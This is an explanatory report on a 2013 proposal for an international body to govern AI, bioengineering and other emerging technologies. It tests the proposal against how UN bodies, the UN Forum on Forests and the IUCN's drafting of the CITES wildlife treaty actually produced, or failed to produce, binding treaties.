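# Creating a new international body to govern emerging technologies and draft a treaty on their catastrophic risks

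## The 2013 proposal and how treaties and international bodies are made

Emerging technologies are those that are still developing fast and whose effects are uncertain. The main ones here are artificial intelligence (AI), bioengineering, nanotechnology and geoengineering, the deliberate altering of the Earth's environment to counter climate change. Concern about AI centres on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. All four technologies could do a great deal of good, but they also carry a global catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of an event that would seriously harm humanity worldwide, up to and including extinction. No single treaty covers that risk across all four. A treaty, also called a convention, is a written agreement between states that binds those that join it under international law.

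In *How to Create an International Treaty for Emerging Technologies*, Grant Wilson and Seth Baum (2013) considered ways to create such a treaty. They favoured a new international body that would bring together United Nations (UN) agencies, non-governmental organisations (NGOs) and experts, study the technologies, and eventually draft the treaty. The two were colleagues at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank that Baum directs, and the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies published their essay on 21 February 2013. According to Baum, in *New IEET Article On International Treaties For Emerging Technologies*, they had tried to crowdfund $8,000 for a full academic article, raised $300, and wrote this essay instead. It therefore outlines the options only briefly and covers some of the hardest steps in a single sentence.

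### Why one treaty for all of them

Wilson and Baum took two premises from their own earlier pieces. One is that the rules have to be global. Wilson (2012), in *Emerging Technologies*, argued that a scientist who dislikes the law in one country can work in another, and gave the example of Richard Seed, a physicist who threatened to clone a human in Mexico or Japan if the United States outlawed it. Wilson then reviewed the treaties that touch on bioengineering and found a gap in each. The Convention on Biological Diversity requires parties to control modified organisms but doesn't specify what laboratories must do to keep them from escaping. The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety is mostly about trade, so it largely fails to cover careless laboratory work within a country. The Biological Weapons Convention has an exception for peaceful purposes, which covers most of the dangerous research, and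 it has no formal system of verification, meaning checks by inspection, measurement or records that parties do what they promised.

The verification gap remained when Rhodes and Kemp (2024) surveyed the field in *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, first published in 2019. The organisation that oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention had about 500 staff, a yearly budget of around €70 million and an inspection regime, while the Biological Weapons Convention had a support unit of three people. Rhodes and Kemp found that governance across all the catastrophic risks was fragmented, with no central body that could coordinate responses or foresee new dangers. They listed solar geoengineering and catastrophic uses of AI among the subjects that governments had largely or completely neglected.

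The other premise is that one regime should cover every emerging technology. Baum (2013), in *Seven Reasons For Integrated Emerging Technologies Governance*, reached this view after a risk-analysis conference where each talk was nominally about one technology but most of the ideas applied to any of them. A single regime could run one good forecasting operation and develop expertise in judging dual-use work, which can bring both benefit and harm, as when the same methods yield new vaccines and new pathogens. It could also maintain relationships with industry, universities and NGOs, apply one standard of openness to laboratories that would rather stay secret, and have one policy for whistleblowers.

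Baum's best reason for a single regime is probably that novel pathogens and the other technologies on his list all come out of research and development by a fairly small number of identifiable people, whereas climate change results from the ordinary actions of people everywhere. A regulator who knows how to deal with laboratories can apply that knowledge to each technology. His political reason is weaker. He hoped that a single regime would need only one legislative battle for all the technologies, but bundling them also gives a government that objects to AI rules a reason to hold up the pathogen rules.

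### The six existing forums

Wilson and Baum first considered existing bodies. The obvious candidate is the UN General Assembly, which includes all 193 member states and is the most common source of global treaties. It can open a treaty for signature itself or start a process that leads to one. But only member states and certain UN bodies can put an item on its agenda, so campaigners without contacts in high office would probably have to start with lower bodies and work their way up.

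One of those is the Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC), which more than 3,500 NGOs could advise through some form of consultative status. Even there, only a state can propose treaty text, and ECOSOC has less weight than the Assembly in making treaties. It could create a subsidiary body, which is one that an existing organisation sets up by its own decision and can change or end. That body could work on a text for ECOSOC to pass up to the Assembly. Wilson and Baum thought this would take "massive political pressure".

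The specialised organisations are easier to interest but too narrow. The World Health Organization (WHO) worked on genetic engineering and nanotechnology, but AI and geoengineering lie outside public health. It was also short of money, and by 2013 it had produced only one treaty, the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control. (A framework convention sets aims, institutions and general duties and leaves the detailed limits to later agreements.) UNESCO, the UN's educational, scientific and cultural organisation, had a commission of 18 scholars who worked on the ethics of new technology. It had also produced many treaties, though mostly on uncontentious matters such as education and cultural heritage. It usually produces soft law, which consists of declarations, codes and standards that states accept without being legally bound. Wilson and Baum rated UNESCO excellent for discussion but unlikely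 to draft a treaty.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) had scientific and economic influence and was already working on nanotechnology and synthetic biology, but it had just 34 members, all developed countries. Its Global Forums let outsiders take part, so Wilson and Baum kept it as a fallback.

That leaves the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), which on their account had the best record of the specialised bodies. It had initiated treaties on the ozone layer and hazardous waste shipments, helped found the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and was familiar with biosafety, nanotechnology and geoengineering. But an engineered virus or a dangerous AI system seemed to fall outside an environmental mandate.

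Wilson and Baum therefore proposed a new body, which they called "perhaps the best option". It would start by exploring the benefits, risks and ethics of the technologies, and "could then eventually transition into drafting a treaty". Several existing agencies could take part together, since each covers only part of the subject. NGOs and experts could also take part, which would make it a multi-stakeholder body, where such groups work alongside governments, with or without a vote. Wilson and Baum named the UN Forum on Forests, the International Union for Conservation of Nature and a chemicals forum called SAICM as precedents. They did not discuss the contents of the treaty, which Wilson (2013) addressed in *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies Through International Law*.

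It is unclear how much say the non-state members would have. In his 2012 piece, Wilson imagined a regulator made up of scientists, lawyers, NGO representatives and officials, who would do most of the work while governments kept a veto. The 2013 proposal says only that NGOs and experts could become "intimately involved", which could mean attending meetings, having a vote, or having a vote that a government can override.

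Wilson and Baum rated ECOSOC lower partly because getting it to create a drafting body would be so hard. But they then recommended a new body, and the first way they suggested of creating it was for an organisation such as ECOSOC to do so. The new body might well have a better mandate and a better mix of people than any of the six forums, but it would be no easier to found.

### Founding a body by resolution or by conference

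Wilson and Baum gave two routes: an existing international organisation creates the body, or an international conference does.

For the UN, the powers are in the United Nations Charter, and four articles matter most:

- Under Article 22, the General Assembly may establish whatever subsidiary organs it considers necessary for its functions.
- Under Article 62, ECOSOC may carry out studies, prepare draft conventions for submission to the Assembly, and call international conferences on matters within its competence.
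- Under Article 68, ECOSOC sets up commissions in economic and social fields, for human rights, and for whatever else its functions require.
- Under Article 71, ECOSOC may make arrangements to consult NGOs.

ECOSOC has 54 member states, each with one vote, and decides by a majority of those present and voting, so 28 governments could create a commission even if every member voted. The General Assembly also decides by simple majority, except on important questions such as peace and security or the budget, which need a two-thirds majority. No parliament has to approve the decision, and the body can exist from the day of the vote.

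In exchange, it gets a fairly weak body. Under Article 10, the Assembly can discuss nearly anything and make recommendations, and a body that the Assembly creates can hardly have more power over states than the Assembly has. ECOSOC's field is economic, social, cultural, educational, health "and related matters", while the Charter places disarmament with the Assembly and the Security Council. An ECOSOC commission's authority to discuss military AI or engineered weapons would therefore be doubtful. Under Article 70, the UN's specialised agencies, such as the WHO, may take part in ECOSOC's deliberations without a vote, while NGOs may only be consulted.

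The other route is for states to meet at a conference and found the body themselves. To create an intergovernmental organisation, a standing body whose members are states, they normally write a treaty. The UN began this way, when government representatives met in San Francisco and agreed on the Charter. The specialised agencies also rest on agreements between governments. Under Article 59 of the Charter, the UN's role in creating another one is to initiate negotiations among the states concerned, and neither the Assembly nor ECOSOC can create one by vote.

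A treaty conference adopts a text by a vote of two thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses a different rule, according to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*. Many conferences prefer consensus, which in effect gives each participant a veto. A conference can also settle for a resolution or a declaration. States often choose the word "declaration" to signal that they do not intend to be bound, as with the Rio Declaration of 1992. A body based on such a text has political backing but no treaty behind it. Whether a text is binding depends on whether the states intended to create legal duties, since its title normally has no overriding legal effect.

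A single conference can adopt both a treaty and other texts. The conference that wrote the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets out rules for treaties, met for two sessions in Vienna and also adopted a set of declarations and resolutions. The General Assembly had convened it by resolution. The UN often convenes conferences on global subjects, so the two routes are less separate than they seem.

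An existing international body can set up a new one quickly by passing a resolution, and can abolish it just as quickly. Founding an organisation by treaty takes longer because governments have to ratify the treaty, but its members then have legal duties towards it.

### From a mandate to binding law

Creating an international body does not necessarily give it the power to write a treaty. The rights to discuss a subject, propose text and negotiate are separate, and states are careful about which ones they grant. For the recent High Seas Treaty, which protects marine life in waters beyond any country's jurisdiction, the General Assembly gave each of these jobs to a different body.

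By the United Nations chronology, the Assembly decided in November 2004 to set up a working group to study the subject. The group held nine sessions between 2006 and 2015. The Assembly did not ask it for recommendations on the scope and feasibility of a new agreement until December 2013, and the group then recommended a binding one. In June 2015 the Assembly accepted this recommendation and created a preparatory committee to suggest elements of a draft text. The committee met four times. According to the United Nations' *Intergovernmental Conference on an international legally binding instrument*, the elements it suggested did not reflect consensus and left every state's position open for the negotiations.

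Those negotiations needed their own negotiating mandate, a formal decision that authorises a named body to negotiate the text of a treaty. That body may be a conference or an intergovernmental negotiating committee, which is a temporary body of states set up to write one treaty. In this case, the Assembly gave the mandate in December 2017 by convening an intergovernmental conference, which held five substantive sessions and adopted the treaty by consensus on 19 June 2023. Adoption fixes a treaty's wording but does not bind anyone to it.

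A government that opposes a treaty has good reason to block the mandate to negotiate it. In November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reported that the 128 parties could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate binding rules. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 governments in favour halfway through the meeting. If all of them were parties, they made up over three quarters of the total, enough to carry a two-thirds vote. But the convention works by consensus, and JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributed the outcome to opposition from the United States and Russia.

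Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, and the meeting settled on a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The verb probably matters less than the fight over it suggests. The Assembly's 2017 mandate for the high seas also used "elaborate", but it required the conference to elaborate the text of a legally binding instrument. The Geneva decision left open whether the instrument would be legally binding and, by requiring consensus, kept the veto in place.

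Once a treaty's text exists, states sign it. The United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012) explains that signature alone does not usually make a state a party. Signing signals an intention to join and obliges the state in the meantime to refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. A state normally consents to be bound by ratifying the treaty. Its government gets whatever approval the constitution requires, passes any laws it needs, and then deposits a formal instrument with the treaty's depositary, which for many global treaties is the UN Secretary-General. A vote in parliament has no international effect without that deposit. There is generally no deadline for ratification, so a state can sign and leave a treaty unratified for decades. A state that never signed can usually still join in a single step, called accession.

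The last stage is entry into force, when a treaty becomes binding, usually after a set number of states have ratified it. According to High Seas Alliance's *High Seas Treaty Ratification Tracker*, the High Seas Treaty opened for signature on 20 September 2023, reached the required 60 ratifications on 19 September 2025, and entered into force 120 days later, on 17 January 2026. It binds only the states that have joined, which numbered 100 by late September 2026 (High Seas Alliance, *The High Seas Treaty reaches 100 parties*, 2026).

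A little over 21 years passed between the decision to study the subject and the treaty's entry into force. The negotiation itself took about five and a half years. The longest stage, more than ten years, came before the Assembly had decided that there should be a treaty. This is a difficulty for Wilson and Baum's proposal, because their body would also study first and draft later, on technologies that change much faster than marine conservation. Delay can also come after a treaty is adopted. The Vienna Convention of 1969 did not enter into force until January 1980.

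States can save some time by agreeing on a framework convention while the details are still in dispute, then adding specific obligations in a protocol, a later treaty attached to the framework. The standard example is the protection of the ozone layer, with a framework convention in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol, on the substances that deplete it, in 1987. According to the United Nations guide, such protocols make treaty-making simpler and faster. This approach should suit technologies whose details keep changing, provided states can agree on the framework.

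### Political will, and what the essay left open

Wilson and Baum acknowledged that this would be difficult. Besides the organisational and technical work, they pointed to "treaty fatigue": some developing countries lack the resources to administer more treaties, and some developed countries dislike international law or do not want to divert more money to treaty obligations. They thought the political will to overcome this might come from relentless campaigning, an imminent threat, or an actual global catastrophe. They still urged governments to act in the relatively near future.

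Campaigning is the only one of these that anyone can choose to do. A threat helps only if it looks imminent to the governments that can block a mandate. Judging by the autonomous weapons talks, alarm among a majority of governments seems not to be enough under a consensus rule. Waiting for a catastrophe is a poor plan because the worst of these risks might leave nobody alive to negotiate.

Wilson and Baum also left open how a body that studies an issue becomes one that drafts a treaty. The way to find out is to compare bodies that tried to do this or had the chance. For each, we need to know who founded it and whether they did so by resolution or by treaty, who its members were and which of them could vote, who held the negotiating mandate, and how long it took to get from the founding to a treaty in force, if there ever was one. For the high seas, the group that did the studying did not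 hold the negotiating mandate. The dates need some care, since a treaty can follow a body that contributed little to it.

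## The UN Forum on Forests, a body that never produced a treaty

Wilson and Baum gave the UN Forum on Forests as their example of a body created by ECOSOC, and said it aimed "to create a legal framework for forests". This overstated the Forum's aim, because ECOSOC had only told it to consider recommending a mandate for such a framework, and by 2013 the Forum had settled for a non-binding text.

### From Rio to resolution 2000/35

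Governments took up global forest policy at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. Industrialised countries wanted a convention but dropped the idea when developing countries opposed it, according to Down To Earth's *An international forum on forests promises to bring in real change*. India argued that a convention would undermine the right of forest communities to manage their forests. Developing countries also feared that a convention would impose a Western model on them, according to India Environment Portal's *Wood headed proposal*. Governments settled for a set of Forest Principles, whose official title begins "Non-legally Binding", and a chapter on deforestation in the summit's action plan, Agenda 21.

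Two temporary bodies then took up the subject under the UN's Commission on Sustainable Development. Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on UN environmental talks, gives their history in *4th Session of the Intergovernmental Forum on Forests (IFF-4)* (2000). The Intergovernmental Panel on Forests met four times between 1995 and 1997 and produced about 140 proposals for action, but it could not agree on finance, trade, or whether to start negotiating a convention. The General Assembly therefore decided on a successor, the Intergovernmental Forum on Forests, and told it to work towards consensus on international arrangements, "for example, a legally-binding instrument".

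The successor held its last session in New York in early 2000, where the dispute over a treaty split both rich and poor countries instead of setting one group against the other as usual. Canada, Switzerland, Russia and Malaysia supported a binding treaty. The European Union (EU) had supported one too, but said it was open to other forms. The United States and Australia wanted a non-binding arrangement, India opposed a treaty, and Brazil thought there was too little consensus or knowledge to start negotiating one. African governments would not support a treaty without a workable way of financing it. One developed country replied that its government would not release funds until there was a legal arrangement.

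Some treaty supporters refused to accept a new forum unless the text also mentioned a treaty, while their opponents wanted a forum without one. They argued through the final night. Canada asked for wording about developing a legal framework, but the Group of 77 and China, which negotiates for developing countries, objected to the word "develop". At 5:55 a.m. on 12 February, a co-chair presented a compromise under which states would consider, within five years, recommending "parameters of a mandate for developing a legal framework on all types of forests". Both camps thought they had won, though one delegate predicted that "a vast array of lawyers" would one day spend public money working out what the negotiators had meant.

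ECOSOC founded the UN Forum on Forests on these terms on 18 October 2000, by resolution 2000/35. ECOSOC's *Report on the 4th session of the Intergovernmental Forum on Forests* (2000) records that it adopted the resolution without a vote. The terms still included the word "develop", but the Forum would first have to agree on the parameters and recommend them to ECOSOC. ECOSOC would then have to pass them on to the General Assembly, which would have to grant a negotiating mandate before treaty drafting could begin.

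### Members, partners and major groups

Under the resolution, every member state of the UN or of its specialised agencies has a seat in the Forum, with full and equal participation and a vote (FAO, 2001). Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2004) reported that no other ECOSOC subsidiary had universal membership at the time.

Negotiators in New York had discussed a problem with placing the new body under the General Assembly. It would have had more political authority there, but NGOs have little access to the Assembly's bodies. Governments instead created a body with universal membership under ECOSOC, giving up the extra authority so that NGOs could take part.

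ECOSOC also invited the heads of international organisations to form a Collaborative Partnership on Forests to support the Forum. It was modelled on an informal task force of eight bodies, including the World Bank, UNEP and the secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity. The partnership has since grown to 16 members. Wilson and Baum wanted a similar arrangement for technology. But the Forum can only give its partners guidance, because each answers to its own governing body. In its *Outcome of the sixth session of the United Nations Forum on Forests* (2006), ECOSOC could only urge the governments on those bodies to help keep the partners' forest programmes consistent with one another.

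NGOs take part as one of the "major groups", the UN's term for non-state interests such as business, trade unions, farmers, women, scientists and indigenous peoples. They can speak at meetings, but under the founding resolution only states can vote. For the ministerial meeting in 2005, the Forum's officers had planned to mix the groups' statements with those of governments. Cuba proposed hearing the groups after the governments. The chairman ruled against the proposal, but after Cuba and Brazil spoke again, the Forum changed the format, according to the United Nations Forum on Forests' *Report of the fifth session* (2005). At the separate dialogue for the groups that year, their representatives read prepared statements and no discussion followed.

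### Putting off the treaty

The Forum spent much of its five years on procedure. In 2001 it recommended setting up an expert group on the legal framework, but it did not settle the group's terms of reference until June 2003. The group's report reached the May 2005 session, the deadline for the treaty question. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *5th Session of the UNFF* (2005) reports that the experts thought binding and non-binding arrangements would need the same basic elements. A treaty would add a legal duty to report on forests and signal more strongly that forests were a global priority.

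The EU, South Korea, Canada, Norway and China spoke in favour of a treaty, though five years earlier China had wanted to build on the non-binding Forest Principles. The United States, Brazil and Nigeria opposed one, and Brazil also rejected numerical targets and even a voluntary code. According to *5th session of the United Nations Forum on Forests*, a daily report on the talks, the EU, with South Korea's support, proposed that the General Assembly set up an intergovernmental negotiating committee, while the United States asked to delete the paragraph on a treaty. The Group of 77 and China proposed returning to the question in 2015, but noted that some of its members disagreed. According to a later issue, Finland regretted the loss of a binding treaty because it believed soft law would attract only soft commitment.

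The session ended without a deal. The chairman's unfinished draft made a treaty one possibility among others for the 2015 review, and promised a voluntary code by 2007. Governments completed the rest of the package in 2006, when ECOSOC adopted four global objectives:

- reversing the loss of forest cover
- increasing the benefits people get from forests
- expanding the area of protected and sustainably managed forest
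- reversing the decline in foreign aid for forestry

Governments agreed to work for progress on these by 2015. What each country did towards them, and whether it reported on it, remained voluntary.

The Forum agreed on the voluntary text in the early hours of 28 April 2007, after two weeks of difficult negotiation, and the General Assembly adopted it on 17 December, according to Kunzmann's *The Non-legally Binding Instrument on Sustainable Management of All Types of Forests*. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *UN Forum on Forests* describes it as a series of agreed national and international policies and measures to strengthen forest governance, investment and public participation.

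At the 2015 review, governments kept this instrument and renamed it the UN Forest Instrument. They also extended the arrangement to 2030 and set priorities for a network that helps countries find money for forestry. A strategic plan with six Global Forest Goals followed in 2017, according to UN Web TV's *United Nations Forum on Forests (UNFF)*. The leading goal is to halt and reverse forest loss by 2030, much the same aim that governments had set in 2006.

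The Forum most recently met in May 2026, and Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *21st Session of the UNFF* (2026) describes a body short of money and preparing for a final review in 2030. That review is probably the next real chance for a treaty. Malaysia asked for a stronger framework like those for biodiversity and climate, both of which rest on treaties, and Brazil wanted governments to consider all the options for supporting the arrangement. The resolution that governments adopted deals only with how to prepare the review.

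Voluntary contributions to the Forum's trust fund fell by 53% in 2025, and its regular budget fell by 15%. The United States, formerly one of the main donors, appeared once during the week, to dissociate itself from the earlier election of an Iranian vice-chair. In January 2026 President Trump had ordered the country to withdraw from dozens of organisations. The Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) lists the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs, which houses the Forum's secretariat, but not the Forum itself.

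### Why there is no treaty

Conflicting interests explain most of the failure. Governments had deadlocked over a convention eight years before the Forum existed, and they brought the same disputes about money and sovereignty to it. When the 2000 talks closed, the Group of 77 and China said that the real issue was control of the world market in forest products, 53% of which belonged to five countries. The treaty's supporters were also divided, with some wanting better forest management, others protection for their trade, and others new funds. They could not count on campaigners either, because some NGOs feared that a treaty would legitimise bad forestry, and indigenous peoples feared for their rights.

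The Forum's weak powers are a less convincing explanation. The Forum could neither negotiate a treaty nor make anyone else do so, but the General Assembly could have set up a negotiating committee whenever enough governments wanted one, as the EU proposed in 2005. The Forum's members could also vote, so no single government had a veto, unlike at the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, where decisions required consensus. Supporters probably held back because winning a vote would likely have produced a treaty without Brazil and the United States, two of the countries with the most forest.

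The political scientist Radoslav Dimitrov gave a more cynical account in *Hostage to Norms* (2005). He asked why governments that had repeatedly failed to agree on forests created another institution instead of giving up. He argued that a norm of environmental cooperation makes it hard for governments to walk away from talks, even failed ones, so they keep the talks going in a form that commits them to very little. He called the Forum a "hollow entity" that states had deliberately deprived of decision-making powers. He also argued that states sometimes design "decoy" institutions to pre-empt real governance. If so, a discussion body can replace a treaty, because a government under pressure to act on forests can point to its attendance at the meetings.

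Good evidence supports part of Dimitrov's claim. In 2000, opponents of a treaty asked for a forum without one, and several supporters objected that a forum alone would not bring action. Later, when the EU pressed for negotiations, opponents could propose a review ten years away. But "hollow" seems too strong. ECOSOC had given the Forum the jobs of monitoring progress, coordinating agencies and helping to raise money, and the Forum agreed the 2007 instrument after Dimitrov's article appeared. His claim about intentions also fits some governments much better than others. Canada, one of the keenest supporters of a treaty, welcomed the 2000 deal as something it had long wanted.

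The Forum plausibly made it easier for governments to delay a treaty. Without it, those that turned one down in 2005 would have had to defend having no global forest policy at all. But it is hard to believe that the Forum stopped a treaty that was already on its way.

The Forum's defenders reply that it has kept countries cooperating. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's analysis of the 2026 session made this case, noting that countries still take part and that no other body with universal membership deals solely with all types of forests. The finance network has supported 39 countries since 2015. ECOSOC (2015), in a draft resolution for the 2015 review, highlighted the 2007 instrument among the arrangement's achievements.

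These results are real but modest. Only 48 countries, less than a quarter of the members, submitted voluntary reports in the latest round. The world's forest area shrank by 40 million hectares in ten years, though nobody can measure whether it would have shrunk faster without the Forum. Coordination was supposed to be the Forum's strength, but in 2010 IUFRO, the international union of forest research organisations, found global forest governance complex and fragmented, and it has since described further layers of complexity.

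One participant suggested in 2026 that the Forum lacks funds partly because of its standing as "a talk shop". It doesn't carry out projects, so it can't draw on the large environmental funds that pay for them. It has also struggled to accept free help. In 2013, China offered to host and pay for an office in Beijing for the finance network. After six formal rounds of negotiation, there was still no final agreement in May 2026, partly because the secretariat had too few people to work out the details.

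### A technology body founded by ECOSOC

Founding the Forum was fairly easy once governments had a compromise. In eight months and without a vote, ECOSOC created a body with universal membership, links to the main agencies and a place for NGOs. Wilson and Baum's warning about political pressure may well apply to a body that works on treaty text, but the Forum's opponents accepted it because they could be confident that it would not write a treaty.

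Its history also counts against the plan to study first and draft later. By 2000 the two panels had discussed forests for five years and produced more than 270 proposals for action. Governments knew more about forests, but they still had not agreed on who would pay or who would control the trade. A technology body could likewise publish excellent work on engineered pathogens or advanced AI for years without bringing governments closer to a negotiating mandate.

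Founders of a technology body could try to avoid this outcome by writing the mandate into the founding resolution, with a date for negotiations to begin, but they would probably have to choose between a weak body and none. Treaty supporters faced that choice in 2000, when some of them called for a negotiating committee with a timetable and got only the clause about parameters.

Campaigners for a technology treaty could argue that an escaped pathogen could kill people in any country, including one that had blocked the treaty. Forest campaigners lacked this argument because a government can treat its forests as its own property, even though their loss affects the climate elsewhere. But holdouts might be a worse problem for a technology treaty. Only a few countries have companies that build frontier AI, and a treaty without those countries would miss most of what it was meant to control.

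If ECOSOC creates such a body, supporters of a treaty should not make their case depend on it. Resolution 2000/35 did not prevent any government from taking the forest question directly to the General Assembly. A technology body could continue its studies while governments sought a negotiating mandate in the Assembly, and a deadlock in either body need not delay the other.

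## The conservation union that drafted the wildlife trade treaty

Wilson and Baum offered the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) as a possible model for their technology body. The IUCN circulated the first draft of a wildlife treaty in 1964 on the authority of a resolution by its own members, without waiting for a mandate from the UN General Assembly. Negotiations on a forest treaty through the UN Forum on Forests could not start without such a mandate. In 1973 governments signed the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species of Wild Fauna and Flora (CITES), which uses permits to control cross-border trade in threatened animals and plants.

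### States and NGOs in one association

Governments, public services and private associations founded IUCN without a treaty on 5 October 1948, at a conference in Fontainebleau, near Paris. IUCN's *Statutes, including Rules of Procedure of the World Conservation Congress, and Regulations* (2025) define it as an association under Swiss civil law, the same legal form as FIFA. A state joins by notifying the director general that it accepts the statutes and paying its first year's dues. A founding conference can therefore create an international body without a treaty and give NGOs full membership from the first day.

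IUCN has no power over governments. Its congress, which meets every four years, sets IUCN's policy but can only make recommendations to anyone else. Under the statutes, IUCN's role in treaties is to help prepare them and encourage states to join.

By October 2025 IUCN had over 1,500 members, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 9–15 October 2025* (2025). They included 92 states, more than 110 government agencies, 1,143 national NGOs, 99 international NGOs and 39 indigenous peoples' organisations. About 18,000 volunteer experts work in its seven commissions, on subjects such as species survival and environmental law.

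IUCN counts government and NGO votes separately because the NGOs would outvote the governments if each member had one vote. Each member state has three votes, but if any of its government agencies are also members, they share one of the three. A national NGO or an indigenous peoples' organisation has one vote, and an international NGO has two. A motion normally needs a simple majority of the votes cast by governmental members and a simple majority of those cast by NGOs and indigenous organisations combined. Abstentions don't count as votes cast.

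Suppose members vote on a motion calling for a treaty on engineered pathogens. The figures below are invented, but the turnout is close to that of real IUCN votes.

| | For | Against | Abstaining | Share of votes cast in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governmental members | 45 | 55 | 50 | 45% | Fails |
| NGOs and indigenous peoples' organisations | 400 | 100 | 150 | 80% | Passes |

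The motion fails despite having 445 votes to 155 overall. Governments could not pass it alone either, so NGOs have much more say here than in the Forum on Forests.

Passing both counts doesn't necessarily show that governments support a motion. IUCN's *Voting Results for Resolutions and Recommendations* (2022) gives the tallies from 2016, when members voted to end the hunting of captive-bred lions. Governmental members cast 72 votes in favour and 20 against, with 64 abstentions. The motion therefore won 78% of the governmental votes cast, but less than half of the total when abstentions are included.

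In *Improvements to the motions process regarding the majority required to adopt motions* (2021), IUCN's governing council proposed raising the threshold for adopting motions to a two-thirds majority on each side. The council complained that in 2016 supporters of closing domestic ivory markets had been so confident of a simple majority that they made little or no effort to negotiate. Some members objected that the change would make it harder to pass new ideas. The congress sent the proposal back to the council, and the statutes still require only a simple majority. A simple majority is adequate for a recommendation, but a government that loses a vote at IUCN can refuse to sign the resulting treaty.

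### From Nairobi to Washington

IUCN's members first tried something weaker than a treaty. In Warsaw in 1960, they urged governments to restrict animal imports in line with the exporting country's rules. But those rules varied widely, and importing governments had no good way to find out what they were, according to a history CITES (2003) published for the treaty's thirtieth anniversary.

Lee Talbot, an American conservationist, discussed poaching with African wildlife officials at a conference in Arusha in 1961. Two years later he took a proposal for a trade convention to IUCN's General Assembly in Nairobi, which passed it unanimously. He recalled in the Endangered Species Coalition's *A Personal Perspective on the Endangered Species Act* that he had worked on the proposal with IUCN's legal adviser, Wolfgang Burhenne.

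IUCN produced a first draft in 1964 and sent formal drafts to all UN members in 1967, 1969 and 1971. Reeve's *Primary Rules* attributes these texts to IUCN's Environmental Law Centre in Bonn and reports that the 1969 and 1971 revisions drew on comments from 39 governments and 18 NGOs. A proposed list of species to protect first appeared at IUCN's assembly in New Delhi in 1969.

That year IUCN also gained a powerful ally. The US Congress banned imports of species at risk of worldwide extinction and recommended an international meeting to adopt a convention, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Celebrating 50 years of the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species* (2023). Having restricted its own importers, the United States had good reason to want other countries to restrict theirs.

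In June 1972 the UN Conference on the Human Environment met in Stockholm and recommended that governments hold a negotiating conference "as soon as possible". The recommendation left open whether a government or an international organisation should convene it. The United States offered to host. Delegates from 80 countries met in Washington on 12 February 1973, with eight more countries and six international organisations observing, and agreed on the text in three weeks. On 3 March, 21 countries signed the treaty, known as CITES. It entered into force on 1 July 1975, after Canada became the tenth country to ratify it.

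IUCN's General Assembly called for a wildlife trade treaty and IUCN's lawyers drafted one, while the Stockholm conference only recommended the conference that governments later held in Washington. Wilson and Baum mistakenly wrote that the Assembly drafted CITES and that the Stockholm conference adopted it. The error affects their advice, because they imagined opening a technology treaty for signature at a similar gathering of heads of state. A summit can help to start negotiations, but it is a poor place to settle the wording of a treaty like CITES, which has 25 articles and three lists of species.

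CITES took about 12 years from the Nairobi resolution to entry into force, compared with more than 21 for the High Seas Treaty. Formal negotiations took three weeks for CITES and five and a half years for the High Seas Treaty. IUCN's drafts probably explain much of this difference, since governments had been reading and criticising them for years before they met. But CITES was also a narrower treaty, and the host government badly wanted it.

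### What governments did to the text

The 1963 resolution asked for controls on "rare or threatened wildlife species or their skins and trophies". The treaty that governments adopted is broader. The Centre for International Law's text of the *Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species of Wild Fauna and Flora* (1973) covers plants as well as animals, and it applies to specimens that ships bring in from waters outside any country's jurisdiction. The histories by CITES and Reeve don't separate governments' comments from those of NGOs, so it is hard to say how much of this expansion came from governments. The Stockholm recommendation already included plants, so that change at least came before the Washington conference.

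Governments also raised practical objections. Talbot told the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service that Britain supported the treaty but doubted that untrained customs officers could tell an African spotted cat from a leopard. The Service was starting to write identification manuals, which he said helped both during the negotiations and later, when countries had to apply the treaty.

By 1972 IUCN no longer had sole control of the draft. Earth Negotiations Bulletin describes a unified working paper by IUCN, the United States and Kenya, while CITES credits the United States with the revision that delegates used in Washington. In both accounts, a government helped write the text before the conference opened. IUCN could write drafts and circulate them for comment, but only states could decide which draft to negotiate from, adopt the treaty and take on its duties.

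The final text includes a procedure for updating its lists of species that would be useful for fast-moving technologies. The parties meet regularly and can add a species to either of the two main lists by a two-thirds vote. The change then binds every party that doesn't formally opt out, without new ratification. CITES has kept up with changes in the trade this way for decades, while its main text has stayed largely the same.

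### IUCN's later drafts

IUCN tried the same method again in the 1980s, when its lawyers drafted articles for a biodiversity treaty that dealt mainly with conservation. UNEP then brought governments into the process, and developing countries insisted that the treaty also cover access to genetic resources and a fair share of the benefits from using them. Governments adopted the Convention on Biological Diversity in 1992. IUCN had helped put biodiversity on the agenda, but it had much less influence over the final terms.

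Jeffrey McNeely of IUCN, writing in the CITES anniversary newsletter, contrasted the wildlife treaties of the 1970s with the conventions that came out of the 1992 Earth Summit. He complained that most negotiations under the later conventions had got stuck on "who is going to pay how much for what", and had sometimes left the science behind. McNeely was not a neutral observer, but forest talks stalled over much the same question.

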